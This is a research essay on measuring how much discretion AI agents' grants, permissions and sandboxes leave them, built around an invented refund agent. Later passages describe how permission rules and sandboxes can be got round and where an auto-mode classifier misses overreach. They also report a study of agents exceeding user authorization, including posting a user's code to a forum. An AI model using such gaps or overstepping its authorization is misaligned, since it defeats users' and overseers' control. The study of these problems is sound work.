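| | Provision in the refund agent's grant | Closest rule for statutes | Delegates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decide what counts as enough evidence of a fault | Setting decision criteria | Yes |
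| 2 | Ask customers for whatever documents you need | Issuing subpoenas | Yes |
| 3 | Waive the 30-day return limit in deserving cases | Granting waivers | Yes |
| 4 | Choose a courier and book the collection | Signing contracts | Yes |
| 5 | Give store credit, in an amount you think fair, to customers we have let down | Grants whose size or recipients the agency chooses | Yes |
| 6 | Dispute a card chargeback if you think we would win | Bringing lawsuits | Yes |
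| 7 | Try out different ways of presenting refund offers | Demonstration projects | Yes |
| 8 | Handle complaints about outside sellers as you see fit | New program with discretionary powers | Yes |
| 9 | The budget for store credit is $2,000 a month | Authorizing funds | No |
| 10 | Send the manager a weekly list of refunds | Writing reports | No |
| 11 | Start three copies of yourself if over 50 customers are waiting | Hiring staff | No |
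| 12 | Pass foreign-language messages to the translation agent, under these same rules | Moving existing authority | No |
| 13 | Draft a reply for the manager if a customer threatens to sue | Making recommendations | No |
| 14 | The manager checks a sample of refunds every Friday | Audits | No |
| 15 | Look up the order before replying | None (fixed duty) | No |
| 16 | Send refunds to the card the customer used | None (fixed duty) | No |
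| 17 | Refund delivery in full if we sent the wrong item | None (fixed duty) | No |
| 18 | Do not refund gift cards, sale items or personalized goods | None (prohibition) | No |
| 19 | Get the manager's approval for refunds above $200 | None (approval rule) | No |
| 20 | Tell customers whose claims you refuse how to appeal | None (fixed duty) | No |

Eight of the 20 provisions delegate, so the delegation ratio is 8/20, or 0.40. Several of the other twelve limit the agent's authority and will count toward the constraint ratio.

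The table omits two kinds of delegation on the list. One is extending discretionary authority that would otherwise expire, as when the shop renews a trial that lets the agent set its own discounts. The other is creating a new commission, board or agency, which resembles letting the agent start other AI agents.

Permission to start other agents is hard to code because creating a new body counts as delegation but hiring staff does not. It should count as delegation if the new agents gain authority that the first one lacked, or if the first one decides what authority they get. Three copies working through a queue under the same rules are extra staff. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* describes a hospital system in which a coordinating agent divides the work among three specialist agents, each with a fixed scope. This only moves existing authority. If the coordinator could create a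 fourth specialist and choose its tools and instructions, that would be delegation. An unqualified "you may start other agents" should count as delegation unless the software limits the new agents to the first one's permissions.

Under these rules, having an agent draft a reply for the manager's approval does not count as delegation, and neither does having the hospital agent draft discharge instructions for a clinician. A manager who approves every draft unread has in practice handed over the decision, but a coder cannot tell that from the text.

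"Run the tests" usually gives an agent no discretion. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) separates authorizations, which cover what an agent is permitted to do, from obligations, which cover what it must do or avoid. An obligation to run a fixed set of tests leaves the agent nothing to decide, much like Congress's order to raise Social Security benefits by exactly 11 percent. "Run whichever tests seem relevant" is also an obligation, but it delegates because the agent chooses the tests. "Write tests for every change" is harder to code. Almost any instruction leaves some details open, and a coder who counted them all would find delegation everywhere. A workable rule is to count an open detail as delegation only if the text invites a choice that the principal would recognize as a decision. Under this rule, "Write tests for every change" does not delegate.

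When "use your judgment" applies to a particular matter, such as whether a photo proves damage, it is part of that provision and makes the provision delegate. The phrase may also matter when it stands alone. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that had a general instruction to be resourceful and a specific one not to install a certain tool. After reading some forwarded content, the agent favored action over restraint. The paper attributes this to the content making the general instruction more prominent, which is an interpretation of a single incident. It is still reason enough to count a free-standing "use your judgment" as one delegating provision and to flag it, since its effect may be much broader than that of one provision in twenty. Such phrases may be uncommon, since Zarzycki's models classed only 3.5 percent of directives as vague.

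Tool permissions need separate treatment, and so do matters that the text never mentions, because a count of provisions cannot detect silence.

### How splitting and merging move the ratio

The refund agent's ratio of 0.40 depends on where the coder draws the boundaries. Each row below changes the original list in one way without changing the agent's actual authority.

| Coder's choice | Delegating / total | Ratio |
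|---|---|---|
| Original list | 8 / 20 | 0.40 |
| Split choosing a courier from booking it, and count both as delegating | 9 / 21 | 0.43 |
| Split the prohibition on three kinds of refund into three | 8 / 22 | 0.36 |
| Merge provisions 15 to 17 into one standard procedure | 8 / 18 | 0.44 |
| Add ten sentences of background about the shop | 8 / 30 | 0.27 |
| Split every provision in two | 16 / 40 | 0.40 |

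The last row shows that fine splitting is harmless if it is even. Suppose a coder divides each delegating provision into s pieces on average and each of the others into t pieces. The ratio becomes:

r = 8s / (8s + 12t)

When s and t are equal, they cancel and the ratio stays at 0.40. With s = 1 and t = 2, the ratio falls to 8/32, or 0.25. Uneven splitting is a risk because people tend to write prohibitions as lists and delegations as single broad phrases. "Handle complaints as you see fit" may cover a dozen decisions, but no coder could say how many. Splitting every list while leaving broad phrases whole would make agents look more tightly controlled than they are.

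The best protection is to write the splitting rules before coding begins and have two people split the same grants independently. Clearer definitions can improve agreement. In *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects*, Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues (2026) had two people code the topics in five Cursor files, and their agreement was 0.674 on a scale where 1 is perfect. After they discussed the disagreements and tightened the definitions, agreement on five new files was 0.897. Ten files is a small test, and deciding whether a provision delegates may be harder than naming its topic. If two coders still split a grant differently, a study should report both ratios.

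## Coding the constraints on an AI agent

The refund agent's delegation ratio would still be 0.40 if the shop replaced the monthly cap on store credit with some other fixed rule. The constraint ratio should capture that kind of difference. To calculate it, a coder needs a list of constraints that suits software and must decide whether to count the kinds of constraint in a grant or every constraint.

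### The fourteen categories for an AI agent

Most of the fourteen categories that Epstein and O'Halloran used for statutes have a reasonable counterpart in an AI agent's grant of authority. The mapping below is an untested proposal, and coders should expect to revise it after a trial run.

| Category in statutes | Counterpart for an AI agent | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment power limits | A list of the models or other AI agents it may start | Fair |
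| Time limits | Access that expires, such as a login valid for 30 days | Good |
| Spending limits | A cap on money, steps or computing time | Good |
| Legislative action required | The principal's approval before an action | Good |
| Executive action required | Approval by someone else, such as another department or a second AI model | Good |
| Legislative veto | A set period in which the principal can cancel or roll back an action | Fair |
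| Reporting requirements | A log or summary that the grant asks for | Good |
| Consultation requirements | A duty to ask someone before acting, without needing their consent | Good |
| Public hearings | A proposal left open for outsiders to comment on | Poor |
| Appeals procedures | A way for affected people to have a human reconsider | Good |
| Rulemaking requirements | A required method, such as writing a plan before editing | Fair |
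| Direct oversight | A review by an auditor or a monitoring program | Good |
| Exemptions | Files, accounts or customers that are off limits | Fair |
| Compensations | Extra notice for people whom a change will inconvenience | Poor |

Consultation and approval are easy to confuse. An agency that must consult someone can ignore the advice, while an agency that needs approval has to wait for it. Most people who write "Ask me before you change the database" probably expect the agent to wait for a yes, even though the wording sounds like consultation. A coder should treat it as approval unless the text suggests otherwise.

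Approval falls into two categories, depending on who gives it. A Claude Code user who switches from manual to auto mode therefore replaces one category with the other, so the number of categories that apply stays the same even though the user has given up a good deal of control.

Rollback is the counterpart of a legislative veto, but it should count as a constraint only if the grant provides for it, for example by holding each refund for 24 hours so that a manager can cancel it. Programmers can usually undo an AI agent's edits with version control, but they already use it for all their code, so its availability is little evidence of how tightly they meant to limit the agent. Rollback also works only for some actions, since nobody can recall an email that the customer has read.

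Rulemaking requirements need a similar baseline. For statutes, Epstein and O'Halloran counted only procedures that went beyond the general statute on agency procedure. Configuration files contain many required procedures, such as running the tests before saving a change. If all of them counted, nearly every programming agent would have this constraint, and the category would not distinguish between grants. The agent's closest equivalent to the general statute is the default behavior set by its vendor, so a coder could count only procedures that add to it. Likewise, an instruction to send a weekly summary is a reporting requirement, but a log that the software keeps automatically is not.

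Exemptions can be coded for an AI agent once the coder drops the requirement that they be temporary, because a folder or account that the agent may not touch is usually off limits permanently.

Public hearings and compensations rarely apply to AI agents. A hearing lets members of the public speak before an agency makes a decision that affects them, and few AI agents make such decisions. The closest equivalent might be an open-source project that requires its agent to post a proposal for a week of comments. Compensations are concessions to groups that new rules will hurt, and most tasks for AI agents involve no such group.

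Researchers also changed the list when they adapted it to European Union law. Their twelve categories omit appointment limits, direct oversight and compensations. They replace the legislative veto with two categories, one for cases where the legislature can choose to step in and one for cases where another executive body can. These two categories could be useful for AI agents, since many users watch an agent work and interrupt it only occasionally.

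Keeping all fourteen categories makes the scores comparable with those published for statutes. An AI agent's grant will rarely contain more than twelve of them, but no law in Epstein and O'Halloran's sample contained more than twelve either.

### Constraints that statutes do not have

Congress can forbid an agency to write letters, but it cannot make the agency unable to write them. The maker of an AI agent can do this by leaving out the email tool. Several other limits on AI agents also have no place among the fourteen categories:

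- isolation, where the agent works in a closed copy of the system
- read-only access to files or accounts
- rate limits, such as no more than 20 refunds an hour
- stop conditions, like the rule that halts the hospital discharge agent when chart data stay missing for two hours
- limits on memory, such as erasing the agent's notes every night

The list also omits limits on the content of a decision, a gap it already had when applied to statutes. A rule that store credit may not exceed half the purchase price, like the payback rule for military base closings, limits what can be decided rather than the procedure for deciding it.

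Whether the principal is present may also matter, though Epstein and O'Halloran's list has no category for it. LSE's *Understanding the role of joint bodies in EU external relations* (2022) describes the committees through which the EU and other countries carry out their agreements. Member states may let the European Commission, the EU's executive, represent them there, and may even choose not to attend. A user who leaves an AI agent running unattended does something similar.

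A coder could add categories for these limits, but each addition changes the score. Suppose the list grew from 14 categories to 18, and the refund agent had 5 of the original categories and none of the new ones. Its constraint ratio would fall from 5/14 to 5/18, and its discretion index would rise from 0.257 to 0.289, even though the grant had not changed. The coder should therefore settle the list before scoring anything and keep it throughout the series.

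Some constraints are also in other documents. *Where does implementation lie?* (Migliorati, 2020), a study of 309 EU laws, does not score the discretion of the EU's specialized agencies, because laws often just mention an agency, while its founding act contains its tasks and constraints. The same problem arises when one AI agent passes work to another. The refund agent's instructions mention a translation agent, but that agent's limits would be in its own configuration. A coder should either collect that configuration too or leave the translation agent unscored.

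### Scoring the refund agent

The variation measure is the share of listed constraint types that appear at least once, the kind of constraint ratio that Epstein and O'Halloran used. The frequency measure is the total number of constraints divided by the number of provisions. Both include written limits whether or not the software enforces them.

To illustrate a time limit, suppose the shop lets the refund agent try out different refund offers only until June 30. This is a condition on an existing provision, so the number of provisions stays at 20. The grant then contains 9 constraints of 5 types.

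| Type | Constraints in the refund agent's grant | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $2,000 a month for store credit; a fixed number of extra copies of itself | 2 |
| Approval | The manager approves refunds above $200; the agent only drafts replies to customers who threaten to sue | 2 |
| Reporting | A weekly list of refunds; a sample for the manager to check each Friday | 2 |
| Exemption | No refunds for gift cards, sale items or personalized goods; no refunds to any card except the one the customer used | 2 |
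| Time limit | Trials of refund offers end on June 30 | 1 |

With a delegation ratio of 0.40, the two versions of the discretion index are:

variation measure: 0.40 × (1 − 5/14) = 0.257

frequency measure: 0.40 × (1 − 9/20) = 0.22

Only the first formula is Epstein and O'Halloran's index. Anyone who reports the version with the frequency measure should label it as an extension.

Suppose the shop replaces one of the two approval duties. When a customer threatens to sue, the agent must now send a standard acknowledgment instead of drafting a reply for the manager. The grant still has 20 provisions, and 8 of them still delegate. By the variation measure, the index stays at 0.257 because the approval rule for large refunds keeps approval on the list of constraint types. By the frequency measure, it rises to 0.40 × (1 − 8/20), or 0.24. If the shop had deleted the duty without replacing it, leaving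 19 provisions, both scores would have risen because the delegation ratio would have gone up.

Another coder could reach different totals from the same text. The Friday check might count as direct oversight, since the standard example of that category is an audit by the General Accounting Office, which worked for Congress much as the manager works for the shop. The table lists it under reporting because the manager only reviews a record of finished refunds. Looking up the order before replying could count as a rulemaking requirement, though any competent refund clerk would do it without being told. Telling customers how to appeal could count as an appeals procedure, though the provision only informs them of a right they presumably already have.

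A coder who decided all three cases the other way would find 8 types and 11 constraints, giving an index of 0.171 by the variation measure and 0.18 by the frequency measure. The variation score would fall by a third and the frequency score by less than a fifth, partly because moving the Friday check to its own category adds a type but not a constraint.

### The dispute over the two measures

Franchino and three co-authors trace the measures to different ideas of how legislators exercise control. In what they call the toolbox perspective, legislators have a fixed set of tools, and each tool they use applies to the whole law, so it makes sense to count the types of limit. In the design perspective, legislators attach whatever limits they like to each power they grant, so every limit should be counted.

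An early European transport regulation illustrates the difference. It let the Commission postpone a deadline for new transport documents after consulting the Council, where member states' ministers meet. It also let the Commission penalize carriers that charged discriminatory rates, after consulting the countries concerned. The variation measure records only whether a law requires consultation. If the Council had let the Commission impose penalties without consulting those countries, the Commission would have had more discretion, but the score would have been the same.

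Franchino and colleagues compared the measures on two sets of major EU laws, 158 from 1958 to 1993 and 276 from 1985 to 2016. The correlation between the measures was 0.70 for constraints on the Commission but only 0.44 for constraints on national authorities, which carry out much of EU law. Both correlations were weaker in the newer set of laws. The choice of measure therefore matters considerably, at least for laws that national authorities carry out.

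The two measures differed most for laws of unusual length or with unusual patterns of constraint. A 2013 directive with 551 provisions contained 7 of the 12 types of constraint on national authorities but only 22 constraints in total. Its constraint ratio was 0.58 by the variation measure, the highest in the data, and 0.04 by the frequency measure, which was below average. Two short directives on the training of nurses and midwives set out detailed rules on schooling and hours of training, all of one type, and scored 0.08 by the variation measure but between 0.36 and 0.38 by the frequency measure.

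Franchino and colleagues prefer the frequency measure partly because it registers repeated use of the same constraint, which they take as a sign that legislators wanted more control. It is also less sensitive to length. Long laws tend to include at least one example of many types of constraint, so the variation measure tended to exceed the frequency measure by more in longer laws (the correlation with length was 0.59 for the Commission and 0.66 for national authorities). The variation measure is also coarser. Each new type adds 1/12 to the ratio however long the law is, so a coder's mistake usually distorts it more.

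The point about length matters for AI agents because their instructions vary widely in length and may well grow. Suppose a project adds to its configuration file for two years while keeping the same proportion of limits. The file would probably gain new types of constraint, so the variation measure would make the project appear to be tightening its control.

The argument about coarseness is weaker for short grants, because the frequency measure is the coarser of the two when a grant has fewer than 14 provisions. Among the EU laws, 92 percent had more than 12 provisions, so one more constraint in those laws changed the frequency measure by less than 1/12. For the refund agent, with 20 provisions, each constraint changes the frequency measure by 0.05, and each type of constraint changes the variation measure by about 0.07. For a request with four provisions, a single constraint changes the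 frequency measure by 0.25.

The choice of measure can also affect a study's findings. Using the variation measure, Migliorati found that national authorities had roughly twice as much discretion as the Commission. Franchino and colleagues, who include Migliorati, argue that such studies have especially underestimated the constraints on national authorities, because the variation measure was lower than the frequency measure in 17 percent of laws for national authorities and only 3 percent for the Commission. The gap in discretion would then be smaller than Migliorati found. But the variation measure was higher than the frequency measure in 67 percent of laws for national authorities and 56 percent for the Commission, so switching to the frequency measure could narrow or widen the gap overall.

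None of this shows directly which measure better captures what legislators intended. Franchino and colleagues had no independent record of intent to compare the scores with, and they defend the frequency measure mainly by arguing about which errors are more plausible. Their argument is fairly good, but the variation measure has advantages that matter more for AI agents than for statutes.

### The case for counting types

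The variation measure requires only fourteen yes-or-no answers, which don't depend on how the coder divides the text. If the coder splits the refund agent's ban on three kinds of refund into three provisions, the totals become 22 provisions and 11 constraints. The index then falls from 0.257 to 0.234 by the variation measure and from 0.22 to 0.18 by the frequency measure. The frequency measure drops about twice as much because splitting affects both of its ratios. Statutes come with numbered sections, but in most configuration files the coder has to decide how to divide the text.

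Repetition causes a similar problem. People may put the same prohibition in a system prompt and again in a configuration file, perhaps because the agent ignored it the first time. The frequency measure would count it twice unless the coder removed the duplicate, but the constraint ratio in the variation measure would stay the same.

Some constraints also apply to everything the agent does. If the shop's login for the refund agent expired on June 30, the agent would lose all eight of its delegated powers that day. The frequency measure would count this as one constraint, the same as an end date on a single trial. *Measuring actual discretion of the European Commission* (Gastinger and Heldt, 2022) separates "universal" constraints, which affect the whole act of delegation, from "specific" ones tied to particular powers. An EU regulation on development aid contained both kinds. The whole program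 ended in 2020, and legislators could revoke the Commission's power to adopt further rules in four specific areas. A coder needs to record only that the end date exists, but for the power to revoke, the coder also needs to record how many areas it covered.

The extended index can also rise when the agent gains no discretion, because both of its ratios are divided by the number of provisions. Take a grant with 20 provisions, of which 4 delegate, and 14 constraints. Its index is 0.20 × 0.30, or 0.06. If the principal adds four fixed duties, which give the agent nothing new to decide, the index rises to about 0.07 because the constraints are now a smaller share of the provisions. This can happen whenever the number of constraints is more than half the number of provisions. The variation measure avoids the problem because extra duties lower its delegation ratio without changing its constraint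 ratio. A coder who uses the frequency measure should also count at most one constraint per provision, since otherwise a heavily constrained grant could have negative discretion.

The frequency measure seems better for comparing long grants of different lengths, provided that the same splitting rules apply to all of them. The variation measure is better for short grants and for comparisons with the published scores for US statutes. A coder who records each constraint along with its type can calculate both with almost no extra work. If the measures differ on which of two grants leaves more discretion, a study should report the difference and examine the texts of the grants.

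### Should some constraints count more than others?

Both measures give equal weight to an approval duty and a reporting duty. This is hard to defend for the refund agent, because the approval rule can stop a $300 refund before the money leaves the shop, while the weekly list may not show it until six days later.

Weights would allow for such differences, but the index is sensitive to small changes in them. If each of the refund agent's two reporting duties counts as half a constraint, the total falls from 9 to 8 and the index by the frequency measure rises from 0.22 to 0.24, the same change as removing an approval duty. If each approval duty counts double, the total is 11 and the index is 0.18. Both weightings seem reasonable, and no data are available to choose between them.

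The strength of a constraint also depends on circumstances not described in the text. Requiring approval for refunds above $200 hardly limits an agent whose typical refund is $30. If a manager approves requests without reading them but studies the agent's weekly report and rewrites the instructions after each surprise, the reporting requirement could limit the agent more than the approval requirement does.

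Constraints also have different purposes, so it may be a mistake to rank them on one scale. *Delegation and Constraints in the National Execution of the EC Policies*, an earlier study of the twelve European categories, argues that legislators used constraints because they wanted their commitments to be credible, knew less than the national administrations, and wanted a flexible but controlled transition to European policies. A reporting duty helps a principal who lacks information, but an approval requirement does little because the principal may not know enough to judge the request.

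Some EU researchers kept twelve categories and weighted them equally, while others reduced the list to five and counted every constraint. *Joint bodies in the European Union's international agreements* (Gastinger and Dür 2021) builds an index of the Commission's discretion from five indicators, with weights based on how often each one appears. Other researchers can repeat this rule, but how often a constraint appears does not measure how much it restricts anyone. Logging, for example, may be common in grants of authority to AI agents simply because it is easy to set up.

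Franchino and colleagues conclude that weights are appealing but hard to use in practice, and that wrong weights do not appear to harm one measure more than the other. For AI agents, equal weights are probably best for the main score, with the counts for each type of constraint published beside it so that other researchers can try their own weights. Researchers who use unequal weights should fix them before scoring and also report the unweighted result. They could also check whether any plausible set of weights would reverse their main comparison. If the refund agent still scores below another agent when approval counts anywhere from one to four times as much as reporting, the exact weight within that range does not matter for that comparison.

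## Measuring permissions and tool access

An AI agent cannot use a tool or login it lacks, so a coder can measure part of its discretion from its settings instead of its instructions. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), such limits on access should keep working as models become more capable, because they don't depend on how the model reasons.

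Principals also grant authority by handing over resources, which counting provisions doesn't measure. Political scientists have the same problem when they measure delegation to international organizations, since an organization's authority depends on its money, staff and independence as well as its charter. An AI agent's resources are mostly logins, budgets and computing time. An agent told to "help customers with refunds" has far more authority if its login can move money than if it can only view orders.

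### Counting what the refund agent can do

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, define a permission as an operation paired with a resource, such as reading one customer's order. With that unit, a coder can build the measure in six steps:

1. List the AI agent's tools.
2. List the resources that each tool can reach.
3. Mark whether the agent can read or write each resource.
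4. Mark whether anyone can undo the action.
5. Mark whether someone must approve it first.
6. Count or weight the pairs that the agent can use without approval.

The table does this for the refund agent, using invented settings. In this example, the payment software itself holds refunds above $200 until the manager confirms them.

| Tool | Resource | Operation | Can anyone undo it? | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
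| Order lookup | Orders and addresses | Read | – | None |
| Messages | Messages from customers | Read | – | None |
| Messages | Replies to customers | Write | No | None |
| Messages | Notes to the manager and the translation agent | Write | No | None |
| Payments | Refunds up to $200 | Write | No | None |
| Payments | Refunds above $200 | Write | No | Manager |
| Payments | Chargeback disputes | Write | Yes | None |
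| Store credit | Customers' credit balances | Write | Until spent | None |
| Courier booking | Collections | Write | Until pickup | None |
| Offer editor | Wording of refund offers | Write | Yes | None |
| Agent launcher | Copies of itself | Write | Yes | None |

The agent has seven tools and 11 pairs, ten of which it can use without approval. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering (changing settings or permissions). The ten pairs are two reads and eight writes, so their weighted score is 2 × 1 + 8 × 3 = 26. If the shop also let the agent edit the list of people who may approve refunds, the score would rise to 35. A large increase seems right, because the agent could then get around its own limit.

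The weights are only a suggestion, and they exclude confidentiality by design, so reading a customer's home address scores 1, the same as reading a price list. They also don't account for reversibility, so a coder should report separately that three of the ten pairs are writes that nobody can undo. Budgets should be reported separately too, because doubling the shop's monthly budget for store credit to $4,000 would change neither the list of pairs nor the delegation ratio.

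Pair counts depend on how finely the coder divides the resources, much as the delegation ratio depends on how the coder splits the text. Researchers comparing several agents should therefore make one list of resources beforehand and use it for every agent.

### Why a count of tools fails

Counting tools is much quicker than listing pairs, but the count can fall even when the agent's access grows. Suppose the shop replaces the seven tools with one command line on its main server, and the agent's account can read and change 20 of the resources in the catalogue, including payroll. The number of tools falls from seven to one, but the number of pairs rises from 10 to 40 and the weighted score rises from 26 to 80.

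What an agent can do depends as much on the access its login gives it as on its tools. Parkinson and colleagues describe a programming agent connected to GitHub through a common type of access token. The agent has about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and it can use them in every repository (a project's store of code) that its user can access. It needs two read-only tools to summarize the open issues in one repository. A narrower token could limit it to that repository without changing what any tool does. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes an even narrower limit, where a checkpoint outside the agent's sandbox verifies that the agent sends code only to one chosen branch of a repository.

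Counting permission rules can also understate an agent's discretion. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) includes a settings file for Claude Code with 11 rules that deny actions and only five that allow them, but one of the five allows every shell command, meaning anything the agent can type at the command line. The accompanying guide says the file blocks all web access. The file does deny the web tools and three common download commands, but according to Anthropic, command rules like these match only the text of a command, so the agent could run the same program by writing the command differently.

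The file also turns on a sandbox, a much stronger barrier that the operating system enforces around the agent's shell commands. But according to Anthropic's current documentation, an agent may retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and any rule that allows the command also allows the retry. Since this file allows every command, a script that downloads a page could probably run outside the sandbox without a prompt. A coder should mark the web as reachable unless the user has turned off such retries.

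*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which a principal needs to limit access: which tools are visible, whether the current step needs the tool, the details of each call (such as the recipient or amount), how much data comes back, and what the agent can pass on to other agents. Counting an agent's tools measures only the first level.

### Coding permission modes and sandboxes

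A permission mode changes the approval column for many pairs at once. The table lists the modes in Claude Code as of late 2026, with a proposed way to code each.

| Mode | What happens | How to code it |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads go ahead; the user approves most edits, commands and network access | Reads allowed; the rest need the principal's approval |
| Accept edits | Edits and common file commands in the project folder also go ahead | Project writes allowed as well; the rest need the principal's approval |
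| Plan | The agent researches and proposes, but cannot edit until the user approves its plan | Edits blocked, then recoded under the mode the user picks |
| Auto | Reads and most project edits go ahead; a second AI model reviews most other actions | Reads and project writes allowed; the rest need another party's approval |
| Don't ask | The software refuses anything that would have needed a prompt | Only pre-approved pairs allowed |
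| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything runs at once | All pairs allowed, except those that a deny rule blocks |

Despite its name, "don't ask" is among the strictest modes. Default settings also vary between products. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven programming agents, found that OpenCode allows nearly everything inside the project folder by default and has no operating-system-level isolation. An empty settings file therefore grants much more in OpenCode than in Claude Code's manual mode.

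A sandbox limits which resources an agent can reach. Claude Code has one, but it is off by default. When it is on, shell commands can normally write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds, and each new internet domain needs approval. The sandbox does not cover the agent's file tools or connected outside services, so a coder should remove pairs only from the command line's row. The coder should also check that the sandbox actually started, because if it cannot start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it.

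Turning on the sandbox can make an agent look both freer and more restricted. The agent needs approval less often, because most sandboxed commands run without a prompt by default, even in manual mode, but it can reach fewer resources. A study should report both changes.

### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, Claude Code applies the user's own rules first, lets reads and most project edits through, and sends nearly everything else to the reviewing model, called a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages of review. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans toward blocking. In the second, which runs only if the first flags an action, the classifier reasons about the case before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might be persuasive but wrong, or web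 pages, which might include hostile instructions. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user.

In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but treated something the user said as consent. A request to clean up a proposed code change, for example, is not consent to overwrite the project's history.

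A human approver may catch fewer dangerous actions than an automated one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands that appeared among ordinary permission prompts, while auto mode caught 89 percent of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation, and would prefer to keep harmful tools and sensitive data out of an agent's reach. A coder should record who approves each action without assuming that a person is the stricter reviewer.

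Auto mode also partly enforces limits that the user only states in conversation. If the user says "don't push", the classifier will block the agent's attempts to send its code to the shared repository. But Anthropic warns that Claude Code does not store this as a rule, so the limit can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation and drops the message that stated it. Limits like this need their own category, between stated and enforced.

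The classifier's standard rules can change as well. Anthropic originally listed pushing directly to a project's main branch among the actions to block, but according to the current documentation, the classifier allows it by default for the repository in use. This is another reason to record the software version along with the settings.

### What vendors report about real permissions

Anthropic's data suggest that many users grant broad access. In June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules covered almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Anthropic published these figures while arguing for auto mode as the default, but they are based on settings and sessions rather than self-reports.

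Surveys of managers are weaker evidence. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 70 percent said their organizations let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. An organization could answer yes whether it had one such agent or thousands. The answers also depend heavily on the question, since 84 percent claimed visibility into how AI uses their systems but only 49 percent said they could see and audit every action. The article quotes an executive at Illumio, a security company with a commercial interest in the problem.

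### Access granted and access used

The principle of least privilege holds that a program should have only the access that its job requires. Real systems often grant far more. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts on cloud services used only 1 percent of their permissions.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, separate the access that a principal grants from the access an agent can reach, the access its task requires and the access it actually uses. Their main measure adds up the unneeded permissions within reach at each step of a task:

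excess access = sum over all steps of (permissions reachable but not needed at that step)

Suppose the refund agent handles a $30 refund in four steps. It reads the customer's message, looks up the order, pays the refund and replies. Each step needs one pair. The excess depends on when the shop grants and removes access.

| How the shop grants access | Pairs reachable at each step | Excess |
|---|---|---|
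| All ten unapproved pairs throughout | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 36 |
| The four that the task needs, throughout | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 12 |
| Each pair when first needed, then kept | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6 |
| Each pair only for its own step | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

Yu and colleagues compared the same four policies in 12 simulated workflows and found average excesses of about 117, 26, 13 and 0. The zero was guaranteed because the simulation specified in advance what each step would need, which a real principal usually has to guess.

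The access an agent uses is not a reliable guide to the access it needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 models in 544 scenarios, in which six of the models chose a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30 percent of the time. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites research showing that models do this more often after a temporary failure. Logs can also understate the access an agent needs, since a refund agent might go months without a chargeback to dispute.

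A discretion score should use the access granted, because an agent that is allowed to dispute chargebacks but never does can still choose to. But a broad grant doesn't always mean that the principal wanted to delegate that much. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 56.1 percent of respondents wanted finer controls, and one wanted to confine agents to chosen folders and tools so they wouldn't need constant watching. Permissions can also build up one approval at a time. When a Claude Code user approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, the software usually saves a rule that applies to later sessions in the same repository.

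Logs show little about actions that an agent could have taken but never tried. *Ajar* (2026) checks whether an agent's defenses would allow calls that the agent never made. A coder could do something similar in a test copy of the shop's systems by requesting a $500 refund, or a refund to a card that the customer did not use.

### Do limits hold when they exist only in words?

If both test refunds went through, the $200 limit and the rule about cards would exist only in the refund agent's instructions. The stated score would still be 10 pairs with a weight of 26, but the enforced score would be 12 pairs with a weight of 32, because the software would allow two more kinds of write. How much this difference matters depends on how well agents follow written limits.

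Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested this with tasks based on 44 documented cases in which an AI agent had exceeded its authority. For each case, they recorded the user's instruction, what would count as completing the task and which actions fell outside the authorization. They expanded the 44 cases into 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. Each task was run with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, a total of 6,864 runs. The researchers left the unauthorized actions technically possible, and a simulated user answered the agent's questions but never volunteered the limits of its authorization.

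Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of runs, ranging from 10.5 to 26.6 percent across the 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and framework. Higher reasoning effort made almost no difference overall. The framework mattered for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, overstepped in about 14 percent of runs in two frameworks and 18.9 percent in the third. In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 percent) than when malicious instructions were planted in their surroundings (17.6 percent).

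Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for agents that didn't. The association remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, framework, effort and subject area. But it doesn't show that asking prevents overstepping, because agents may ask more often in tasks where the limit is easier to notice.

Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. They built the tasks from known failures, so the rate in everyday work could be much lower. But the AI model that judged the runs checked only for actions specified in advance and would have missed any others. The 19.2 percent is also not the rate at which agents break explicit prohibitions, because at least some of the limits were implicit. In one task, the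 user wanted help with a programming error and let the agent consult a forum, and the agent posted the user's code there.

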